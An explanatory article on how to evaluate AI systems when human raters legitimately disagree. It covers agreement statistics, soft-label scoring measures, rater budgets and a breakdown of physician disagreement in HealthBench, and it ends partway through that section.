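# Evaluating judgements that have no single right answer: reporting the spread, keeping the reasons, and leaving contested cases to people

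## Why some judgements have no single right answer

People who build AI systems rely on human judgements to train and test them. They ask raters whether a comment is toxic, whether a medical answer is adequate, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Usually they then keep one answer per item, the gold label, chosen by majority vote or by an expert, and count every other answer as wrong. This works well when a question has one correct answer. But many of the questions raters face have several defensible answers, meaning that competent people can justify different decisions from the stated rules, the evidence or a set of values.

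Natural language inference, a common test of language understanding, includes judgements with no single right answer. Raters read a short description and decide whether a second sentence is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One description in the SNLI dataset is of a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. The second sentence is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Three of the five original raters chose entailment and two chose neutral, so entailment became the gold label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, later gave the item to 100 new raters, screening them with easy questions beforehand and testing them throughout. Fifty chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. A system that answers "neutral" still gets no credit for this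 item, because the gold label follows the original three-to-two vote.

In another SNLI item with the same 3–2 vote, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. The original majority held that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral. A user who sees only the two gold labels cannot tell the evenly split item from the one where the small panel missed the prevailing view. Nie and colleagues chose SNLI items that had divided the original raters, and the majority answer changed in about 25% of the items they re-rated. Those changed items make up less than 4% of the full development set.

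### Four reasons why raters differ

Researchers have made many lists of the causes of disagreement. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of disagreement over legal cases, compares several of these lists and notes that they overlap in their broad categories and differ mostly in task-specific detail. When deciding how to handle a disagreement, it helps to separate mistakes, missing information, vague or incomplete rules, and differing values, because each calls for a different remedy.

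Mistakes are the most familiar cause of disagreement between raters. Raters misread instructions, click the wrong button or lose concentration. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Training, test questions and a better interface all help. Adding raters also helps, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people to mark which medical relation a sentence expresses. One sentence reported only that a physician had identified a relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked it as stating that one causes the other, because they knew this to be true. Adding more experts with the same knowledge would probably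 have made the wrong label look more reliable.

Sometimes raters lack a fact that would settle the matter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which raters preferred different chatbot replies to the same request. One user had written "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a reference to a database program. One reply described what such a server is like; the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user had not said which they wanted. The remedy is to ask the user, show raters more of the conversation, or let them answer that they cannot tell. Hiring more raters would only measure more precisely how people guess.

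Vague or incomplete rules cause raters to disagree even when they have all the facts. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences linked gadolinium agents, which doctors give to patients, with a disease seen in people with kidney failure. Raters had to choose between "cause" and "side effect". The two categories had different definitions, but most experts could not say which one a given sentence expressed. Whoever owns the rule can merge the categories, sharpen them or add a ruling for borderline cases. The parachute item is partly a case of this too, because the instructions define entailment as "definitely correct" but don't say how much ordinary inference a rater may add. As Xu and Jurgens point out, the same text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another, so calling a text ambiguous makes little sense without naming the question.

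Raters who are careful, informed and clear about the instructions can still disagree because their values differ. In another case that Zhang and colleagues collected, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejected physical discipline altogether and the other listed some methods. A rater who thinks all such discipline is wrong and a rater who accepts mild forms of it may agree on every fact about animals. More training would not make them agree unless it meant telling one of them to set their view aside. The options are to report the disagreement, or to give someone the authority to decide and hold them accountable for the decision.

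### What accuracy and kappa measure

Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's answer matches the gold label. It treats a label chosen by a 3–2 vote the same as one chosen by a 5–0 vote. Developers usually check how well the raters agree before trusting the gold labels. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer, but it can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

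Suppose two moderators each judge the same 100 posts, and each calls 90 of them acceptable. They agree on 90 posts:

| | Second moderator: acceptable | Second moderator: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First moderator: acceptable | 85 | 5 |
| First moderator: unacceptable | 5 | 5 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high. But two people who each said "acceptable" 90% of the time at random, without reading anything, would both say it on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the posts and would both say "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would agree on 0.82 of the posts by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

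kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low here because, as the table shows, the second moderator rejected only five of the ten posts that the first rejected. If each moderator had called half the posts acceptable, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

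Kappa corrects only for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0.44 could result from careless moderators, missing conversational context, a badly drafted rule or sincere disagreement about values. A low kappa is therefore a reason to look for the cause, but a poor basis for concluding that the raters did bad work.

### From one hidden truth to variation worth keeping

The idea that raters are fallible observers of a single true answer has a respectable origin in Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which deals with errors in patient records. The paper assumes that each patient has a "true" response and shows how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows that response.

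The procedure goes back and forth between two estimates. The analyst starts with a provisional truth for every item, for instance the majority answer, and counts how often each rater departs from it and in which direction. With those error rates in hand, the analyst works out afresh how probable each possible truth is for each item, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. The new probabilities yield new error rates, and the analyst repeats the cycle until the figures settle. Write z for the hidden true label of an item, y_j for the answer of rater j, and a_j for that rater's error rates. The model is then:

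P(answers to an item) = Σ_z p(z) × Π_j p(y_j | z, a_j)

The method looks for the values that make all the observed answers most probable. It improves on a majority vote because two dependable raters can outweigh three erratic ones.

The model sums over the possible true labels for each item and assumes that exactly one is true. For the parachute item, it might give each label a probability of one half, but that would only mean it is uncertain which label is true. It cannot represent two labels that are both defensible. If a rater consistently applies a different but reasonable standard, the model also assigns that rater high error rates and gives their answers less weight on every other item. These limits matter little for many entries in a patient record, but they are a serious problem for toxicity ratings.

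Aroyo and Welty listed seven "myths" of annotation, the work of labelling data, starting with the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Their best evidence is that disagreement between raters gives information about the item being labelled. When a sentence stated plainly that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, every rater chose the relation "treats". When a sentence reported that DDT had served against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were scarce, the raters' answers varied. The medical experts in the study agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, so using experts would not have produced a single answer either.

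Aroyo and Welty claimed that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative", but their experiments show only that sentences often express a relation unclearly. Whether antibiotics cure typhus does not depend on how people interpret a sentence about it. Aroyo and Welty also still needed a way to identify bad work. Their method marks a rater as low quality if the rater persistently disagrees with the crowd and generally agrees with no other rater. This catches people who click at random, but it might also catch the only person on the panel with a particular background.

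Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. She argued that assuming a single truth makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Her term "human label variation" covers plausible differences between raters and excludes errors such as slips of attention. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the views cannot all be right. She asked researchers to publish each rater's label instead of only the aggregate, since nobody can recover the individual labels from the aggregate.

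Plank and others valued variation largely as a signal that might help researchers build and evaluate better models. On that view, a developer who finds that the extra labels bring no improvement has no further reason to keep them. Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank (2026) therefore argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that variation is worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They focus mainly on preference data, the comparisons between replies that developers use to shape chatbots after their initial training. They observe that the major public datasets of this kind rely on a single annotator or collapse several judgements into one consensus label, so the values of anyone who disagreed are lost before training starts.

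This position paper reports no new experiments and rests on the moral premise that a widely used system ought to reflect the plurality of the people it affects. Readers who reject that premise will find little other reason to agree with the paper. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a practical difficulty even for readers who accept it, because the argument for preserving disagreement between raters applies only to legitimate variation, and nobody can yet reliably separate that from error. Raters' written explanations help to put a split in context but do not fully solve the problem.

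In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They concluded that majority voting regularly silences minority groups, and that statistical methods treat raters as "noisy sensors" and so mistake differing views for errors. They distinguish fairness as uniform procedure from fairness as the removal of actual injustice, and think current practice puts the first ahead of the second. In work they cite on simulated juries, changing the make-up of the panel altered 14% of toxicity classifications. Their thematic review documents how widely researchers share these concerns, but does not estimate how often majority voting does harm in practice.

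### The case for a single label

A gold label can still suit questions that have facts behind them, and the same material can raise both these questions and ones with no single right answer. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used ratings of 300 TikTok posts from the time of a German state election. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can be used when some ratings are missing. Raters agreed well on whether a post was political (0.81) and much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48) or encouraged thoughtful reflection (0.38). Ruiz and colleagues kept the majority label for questions above 0.667, a conventional threshold, and for the others compared the AI models with the full spread of human answers. This seems a sensible first step, but it sorts whole questions, and an individual post can be hard to classify even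 when raters mostly agree on what counts as political.

Other questions have no factual answer but are governed by a rule, and people subject to the rule can reasonably expect it to be applied uniformly. If a platform removes one user's post and keeps an identical post from another because different moderators were on shift, telling the first user that people's values differ will not satisfy them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, make this point about social media companies, which need labels that follow their own content policies even when other policies would be just as valid.

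Sometimes a single decision has to be made even though people disagree, but that is no reason to discard the record of their disagreement. Xu and colleagues, who argue for variation, concede that a court must issue one binding ruling. They point out that courts decide by majority vote and still record the dissenting opinions, where later lawyers can find them.

### Asking for raters' own views, or for one reading of a rule

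Much confusion arises because the people who commission labels don't say whether they want raters' own views or the consistent application of a rule. Röttger and colleagues propose choosing between the two in advance. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views, so the data resemble a detailed opinion survey. This suits a researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech. An engineer who has to enforce a platform's policy needs prescriptive guidelines, under which raters apply one specified reading whatever they personally think. If the instructions leave the choice open, some raters will apply the rule and others will give their own views, and the labels will be of little use for either purpose.

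Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and agreed 74% of the time on average, for a kappa of 0.20 (in a version for more than two raters). The second group received detailed prescriptive guidelines and reached 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The third group had to apply criteria for hate speech but received only a short definition, and its kappa of 0.15 was no higher than the first group's.

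This small experiment on one task shows that people can apply a common reading, but not that the reading is a good one. Aroyo and Welty had already warned that precise guidelines raise agreement without raising quality. In their example, annotators had to treat geographic relations as fixed, so they had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital because of a sentence about her getting away from it. Röttger and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that outsiders can read a written rule and object to it. But this helps less if nobody knows which part of the rule led to a particular label, and according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters generally do not record which guideline they relied on.

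The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines also changes what a low kappa means. Under prescriptive guidelines, it signals that raters misapplied the rule or that the rule has gaps, and either problem should be fixed. Under descriptive guidelines, it may reflect disagreement among the public. Descriptive data also have the problems of any survey, especially the question of whom the raters represent, since a handful of raters per item cannot represent a population.

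### Three responses

Where several answers are defensible, developers and institutions can respond in three ways, and nothing prevents them from combining all of them.

Distributional reporting means publishing the spread of judgements, or a system's results under different defensible choices, instead of a single accuracy figure. It uses the label distribution, or soft label, which is the share of raters who gave each answer to an item. Readers can use this distribution to see how much a test score depends on disputed cases, the items on which qualified raters split. Scoring a system against a distribution requires measures other than accuracy.

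Preserving reasons means keeping each rater's rationale along with the label. A dissent record stores a minority judgement with its reasons and source. A split of 60 to 40 looks the same whether the minority overlooked a sentence or objected on principle, but the rationales may show which. People revising a rule can also use them.

Human governance means that people have the authority to decide contested cases, set thresholds and revise the rules. It is for situations in which one decision must take effect and somebody must be accountable for it. It can include escalation, in which an automated system passes a case to a person, but a reviewer who may only approve or reject single outputs cannot change a vague definition that keeps causing the same dispute.

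## How to score a system against a spread of judgements

A distributional score measures how close a system's distribution of answers, q, comes to the raters' distribution, p. If n raters judge an item and n_c of them choose answer c, that answer's share is p_c = n_c / n. The system's distribution q is the probability it assigns to each answer. Many classifiers output these probabilities directly. For a chatbot that replies in words, testers can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

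Suppose ten raters judge whether a comment is toxic, and six say that it is. The label distribution is 0.60 for "toxic" and 0.40 for "not toxic". System X assigns these answers 0.95 and 0.05, and system Y assigns them 0.60 and 0.40. Both give "toxic" the higher probability, so accuracy counts both as correct, even though X assigns 0.95 to an answer that only six of the ten raters chose. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that a model with 60% confidence in such a case is more valuable than one with false certainty, and that scoring by accuracy alone penalises the model that reports its uncertainty.

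### Four scores for the same comment

Cross-entropy, which developers also use to train classifiers, is

H(p, q) = −Σ_c p_c × ln q_c

Cross-entropy is the average penalty per rater, where each penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave that rater's answer. For X, the six raters who chose "toxic" contribute 0.05 each and the other four contribute 3.00 each, which averages 1.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For Y, the penalties are 0.51 and 0.92, and the average is 0.67. Cross-entropy mainly penalises a system for giving a very low probability to an answer that some raters chose. A system that gave "not toxic" a probability of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so testers usually set a small minimum probability.

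Y matches the raters perfectly and still scores 0.67, because cross-entropy includes the raters' own disagreement. Singh and colleagues split it into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the label distribution, which is zero when raters are unanimous and grows as they disagree more. Only KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, depends on the system, and it is 0.56 for X and zero for Y. Raw cross-entropy can therefore rank systems on the same items, but it is a poor way to compare results from two datasets if raters disagree more on one than the other.

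The order of p and q matters in KL. Singh and colleagues prefer to put the raters' distribution first because the penalty is then heaviest when a system neglects an answer that raters gave. A system that copies the raters' split scores zero in either order. For a split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a system that puts everything on the first answer scores 0.51 in the reverse order, so Singh and colleagues are mistaken when they claim that this system gets the lowest score.

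Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both the infinite penalties and the question of order. It compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

X scores 0.10 and Y scores zero. The worst possible score is ln 2, or about 0.69. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1, and some papers report the square root, so readers need to know which version they have. The measure favours a close overall match and penalises a system less than cross-entropy does for nearly ruling out a minority answer.

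Total variation distance is the easiest to interpret:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_c |p_c − q_c|

Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move from one answer to another to make the distributions equal. X would have to move 0.35 from "toxic" to "not toxic", and Y would not have to move any. Every point of probability counts the same, so if X cut its probability for "not toxic" from 0.05 to 0.01, total variation would rise only from 0.35 to 0.39, while cross-entropy would rise from 1.23 to 1.85. Some papers, including *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), leave out the factor of one half, and on their scale X's distance would be 0.70.

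Soft accuracy measures the overlap between the distributions:

soft accuracy = Σ_c min(p_c, q_c)

X scores 0.65 and Y scores 1. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) developed a family of soft scores of this kind. They rate a related score, soft micro F1, among the best for data with human label variation. When each distribution sums to 1, soft accuracy is 1 minus total variation, so there is no need to report both.

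| Score | System X | System Y | Best possible here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 1.23 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft accuracy | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

X and Y come out in the wrong order if a tester simply picks a rater at random, draws an answer from the system's distribution, and records how often the two answers match. X would match 59% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) and Y only 52%. A system does best on this score by putting all its probability on the majority answer, so the score rewards the overconfidence that distributional scores should expose.

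A system can also improve its average score by expressing more uncertainty on every item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models on the items that Nie and colleagues had each given to 100 raters. Some models learned from majority labels, and others from the same labels with a fixed amount of uncertainty added to every item, a technique called label smoothing. Smoothing cut the KL divergence from 0.226 to as little as 0.175. But it did not improve entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is less certain on the items where raters disagree more. Entropy correlation stayed at or below 0.49 with smoothing, whereas models that learned from the raters' distributions reached 0.64. It is useful alongside the four scores because adding the same uncertainty to every item cannot raise it.

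### How uncertain a ten-rater split is

Y's perfect score depends on which ten people happened to rate the comment. Another ten might have split 7 to 3 or 5 to 5. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a small sample, gives the range of population shares that are reasonably compatible with the count. For an observed share s among n raters it is

[s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

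where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies it to panels of different sizes that all split 60 to 40.

| Raters who chose "toxic" | 95% interval for the population share |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |

Ten raters are too few to show even that most people find the comment toxic, and a hundred are barely enough. The interval is also valid only if the raters are a random sample of the relevant population and judge independently. Few panels meet both conditions, so the real uncertainty is usually wider than the interval.

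Small panels also make gold labels less reliable. If 60% of a population would call a comment toxic, the majority of a five-person panel will call it non-toxic about 32% of the time.

Sampling error distorts some distributional scores as well. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a comment toxic, and a system assigns "toxic" exactly 0.60. Panels of ten would still differ from the system by chance, so its average total variation distance would be 0.12 instead of zero. Adding thousands more comments does not remove this error, because distances are never negative and so the chance differences cannot cancel out. Adding raters reduces it, to about 0.04 with 100 per comment. Cross-entropy is a plain average over raters, so a small panel makes it noisy on any one comment but not systematically too high.

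Many datasets have far fewer than ten raters per item. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, tested hate speech models on English posts with three raters each and Portuguese comments with two. With two raters, the share who call a comment hateful can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the English posts, a model trained on majority labels scored higher on accuracy than one trained on soft labels (0.704 to 0.687) but lower on soft accuracy (0.688 to 0.702). The ranking depended on the choice of score, but gaps this small are hard to trust, and Muscato and colleagues warn that soft scores are unstable when there are few annotations.

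### More items or more raters per item

A team that can pay for 1,000 ratings could have one rater judge each of 1,000 comments, or have 20 raters judge each of 50.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues compared such choices in simulation. They fitted a statistical model to existing datasets and used it to generate human ratings and the answers of two systems. One system drew its answers from the same distribution as the raters. The other was deliberately made worse by mixing in 30% noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest budget at which a significance test could detect the difference at the usual 0.05 level. The table gives that budget for three of their datasets, with the number of raters per item that produced the clearest result.

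| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

When the metric is accuracy, extra raters mostly repeat what the first one established, so the money is better spent on new items. Total variation compares whole distributions, and you need more than a couple of raters to see one. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) supports using up to 100 per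 item under a fixed budget.

A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers only eight comments. That may be enough in a simulation that draws every item from one smooth distribution, but eight real comments are too few to test a moderation system. Pandita, Korn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the results on newly collected data. The best allocation depends on the purpose of the test. For total variation on the toxicity data, 120 raters per comment gave the clearest detection, but five gave the narrowest confidence interval.

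*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items is better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough. This agrees with the simulations for accuracy. It doesn't contradict those for total variation, because total variation has a different target.

The early simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice the same people judge many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by repeatedly drawing items and raters at random from real data, allowing repeats, and recalculating the scores each time. In the toxicity data, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. When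 the researchers kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for Jensen-Shannon distance.

A very small panel cannot score systems reliably, however many items it rates. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines a multilingual benchmark for emotional text in which three raters judged all 290 items. Differences between raters explained 22.1% of the variation in scores, while differences between systems, which the benchmark was supposed to measure, explained 0.7%. Leaving out one rater could change the winner, and one model's rank moved between first and last. Reaching a conventional level of reliability with the 290 items would take 27 raters. Three raters would not reach it even with 500,000 sentences, because each rater's habits carry over to every new sentence.

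So a team has to plan both how many raters judge each item and how many different people are on the whole panel. When the spread matters, 20 raters per item is a reasonable starting point. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that estimates of how polarised raters are improve little beyond 20 per item. Kohli's models got most of the available improvement in KL divergence from about 10 raters per item, but needed 20 to 50 for entropy correlation, which depends more on the size of minority shares. Kohli studied training labels, however, and expects the exact numbers to differ elsewhere.

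### When any acceptable answer counts

Set-valued scoring drops the idea that a system should reproduce proportions. Each item i has a set S_i of acceptable answers, and the system scores a point if its answer is in the set:

score = (1/N) × Σ_i [1 if the answer to item i is in S_i, otherwise 0]

If both answers to the toxic comment are acceptable, X and Y each get the point, and so does a system that answers "not toxic". This scoring method suits systems that have to give one answer. A moderation tool must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a user who asks for a translation wants one good version, even if many exist. Matching the distribution makes more sense when the product is a forecast of opinion, or when someone will use the probabilities in a later step.

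It is hard to decide which answers belong in the set. A tester could include every answer that at least 20% of raters chose, but that cut-off is arbitrary, and sampling error can put an answer on the wrong side of it. If exactly 20% of the population would choose an answer, fewer than two raters on a panel of ten will choose it 38% of the time, and it will be wrongly excluded.

Raters may also accept answers they did not choose. Ten raters might split 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic because they all find both answers reasonable and only slightly prefer the one they chose, or because six think the comment plainly toxic and four think that view absurd. Testers can tell these cases apart by asking raters for every answer they find acceptable, or they can have experts derive the set of acceptable answers from a written rule.

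Set-valued scores are also easy to inflate. Suppose each item on a test has two possible answers, and the test accepts both on 30% of the items. A system that guesses at random will score 65% on average, since it is always right on the 30% and gets half of the rest right. Anyone who publishes a set-valued score should also publish the sizes of the sets and the score for guessing.

### Objections to scoring against raters' answers

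A label distribution includes raters' mistakes along with their considered views. Suppose everyone who reads a comment properly finds it harmless, but a fifth of the answers are random clicks. Half of those clicks will land on "toxic", which gives a 90–10 distribution, and a system will score best by giving "toxic" a 10% probability even though the case is clear. Adding raters of the same quality will only make the estimate of that 10% more precise.

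One reply is that a gold label can also be wrong, and collecting more labels helps to expose the error. *MNIST* is a standard collection of handwritten digits with one official label each. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collected new human labels for *MNIST* and a related set of ambiguous digits. Models scored about 3% higher against the majority of the new labels than against the original ones, which suggests that some of their apparent errors were errors in the original labels. But collecting more labels does not expose mistakes that raters share. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether an LLM judge can stand in for human raters, describes bias shared by people and the model as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations. Testers should therefore remove careless ratings before they calculate a distribution,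 but should not assume that the remaining ratings are free of error.

The spread also depends on whose views the testers sample. If 80% of one group and 20% of another find a comment toxic, a panel with eight members of the first group and two of the second will on average split 68–32. With the proportions reversed, the split becomes 32–68, even though neither the comment nor either group's views have changed. A majority label has the same weakness, but it is harder to notice because readers see no split that might prompt them to ask about the panel. Testers can state which population the raters represent and report large groups separately. But they still have to choose that population, and they cannot use statistics to decide whether a platform should answer to all its users or mainly to those whom the comments target.

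The share of raters who hold a view does not show whether the view is valid. If 70% of raters believe a false medical claim, a system that gives the claim a probability of 0.70 matches their opinions but answers the question badly. Singh and colleagues hold that the distribution is the correct target when raters legitimately disagree, but vote shares cannot show whether a disagreement is legitimate. Answers to factual questions should be scored against the facts. Where a written rule applies, an audit can grade each decision by how well the rule supports it, regardless of how many raters chose it. Even on questions of value, a view held by only 10% of raters may still be well supported.

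The remaining objection is that a system can match the spread and still decide badly. Take a system Z that gives the toxic comment 0.48 and its alternative 0.52. Its total variation of 0.12 is much better than X's 0.35, yet Z would leave the comment up against the majority view and X would remove it. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, argue on these grounds that soft scores measure calibration instead of the quality of decisions. They keep the majority answer as the target but make mistakes on close calls cheaper. For a yes-or-no question, the cost of an error on item i is the size of

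Δ_i = ln[(yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)]

The penalty for a mistake is ln(7/5) = 0.34 on a 6–4 item and ln(11/1) = 2.40 on a 10–0 item, about seven times as much. Normalised excess cost is the total penalty for a system's mistakes divided by the penalty for getting every item wrong. Plain accuracy counts Z's answer against a 6–4 vote as a full mistake, set-valued scoring doesn't penalise it if both answers are acceptable, and normalised excess cost falls in between.

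On a large collection of online comments, a simple toxicity classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalised excess cost of only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments the raters disagreed on. The measure's rank correlation with the error rate was about 0.95 to 0.98, so it rarely changed which system scored better and is mainly useful for showing how serious the errors are. Training systems on the same costs had no consistent benefit.

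This answers the objection only if close votes matter less. A 6–4 split over a possible threat of violence may matter more than a unanimous view of a mild insult. Kang and Mussmann note that testers can substitute real costs, such as legal liability, where they know them. They also warn that unanimity may reflect a shared bias, and that treating errors on disputed items as minor could excuse poor performance on content about marginalised groups with few members among the raters. They recommend reporting who the raters were and checking whether low agreement clusters around particular groups.

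### A model results table

Results on agreed and disputed items belong in separate columns, because an average can hide opposite effects. In Kohli's experiment, heavy label smoothing slightly beat real label distributions on the most ambiguous third of the items (a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167). On the clearest third, its divergence was more than twice as high (0.265 against 0.121).

The table below gives invented figures for a test of systems X and Y on 400 comments. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals of the kind a tester would get by resampling comments and raters together.

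| | Agreed comments | Disputed comments |
|---|---|---|
| Rater population | Adult users of one platform in one country; 160 people, with quotas for age and gender | Same panel |
| Raters per comment | 20 (each person judged 50 comments) | 20 |
| Definition | At least 16 raters gave the same answer | Fewer than 16 did |
| Number of comments | 300 | 100 |
| Average share for the majority answer | 93% | 62% |
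| Uncertainty for a typical comment | 19 of 20 votes: 76% to 99% | 12 of 20 votes: 39% to 78% |
| Accuracy, system X | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) | 0.64 (0.54–0.73) |
| Accuracy, system Y | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 0.63 (0.53–0.72) |
| Total variation, system X | 0.08 (0.06–0.10) | 0.42 (0.37–0.47) |
| Total variation, system Y | 0.10 (0.08–0.12) | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) |

The separate columns show that X and Y are about equally good on agreed comments, but X is far too confident on disputed ones. Y is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to use the system's confidence to pick out comments for human review. A conventional report would give accuracies of 0.87 for X and 0.86 for Y, and most readers would see little difference between them.

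The boundary between the columns is uncertain. If a comment divides the population 70–30, at least 16 of 20 raters will give it the same label about a quarter of the time, and the comment will then be classed as agreed. Publishing the individual labels lets others redo the analysis with a different cut-off.

If an LLM judge supplies the labels, the table needs another row. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model repeats its own answers and whether those answers stay the same when the task design changes. It recommends testing at least two defensible designs on the same items with the same model. The judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the split in human judgements. Kang and Mussmann found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the two on 500 online comments.

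## Repeated-rating studies: where disagreement comes from

A system scores well by matching the raters' split, even if some raters were unsure and would answer differently next week. To study how much of a split is stable, researchers have several people judge the same item or have the same person judge it twice. The method they choose strongly affects what they can learn.

### Physicians judging chatbot answers

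HealthBench, released in 2025, is a dataset for testing how well chatbots answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation and a chatbot's reply, then decided whether the reply met a given criterion. The criteria cover matters such as asking for missing context, hedging and referring emergencies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one combination of conversation, reply and criterion.

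The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since they answered "met" 77% of the time, kappa is only about 0.36.

To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much of the variation in an outcome goes with particular groupings of the data. With "met" coded as 1 and "not met" as 0, the model is:

judgement = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

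The physician effect is how lenient a physician is across all the cases they judged. The criterion effect is how easy a criterion is to meet (the paper calls a criterion a rubric). The residual is whatever these two effects don't explain.

| Component | Variance | Share of total | One standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 7 |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 17 |
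| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% | – |

Differences in how strict physicians are therefore explain very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians who departed most from the norm, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so retraining a few outliers would do almost nothing to reduce it.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% of variance in the residual as disagreement specific to each case, but their model has no separate term for the case. If physicians all agree that one reply meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the replies still ends up in the residual. A rough calculation separates the two components. A 1–1 split has a variance of 0.5 and a unanimous case has none, so a split rate of about 22% implies a variance of about 0.11 between physicians judging the same case. After subtracting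 the physician effect, case-specific disagreement makes up about 59% of the total variance, still by far the largest component, and differences between replies that physicians agree on make up about 23%.

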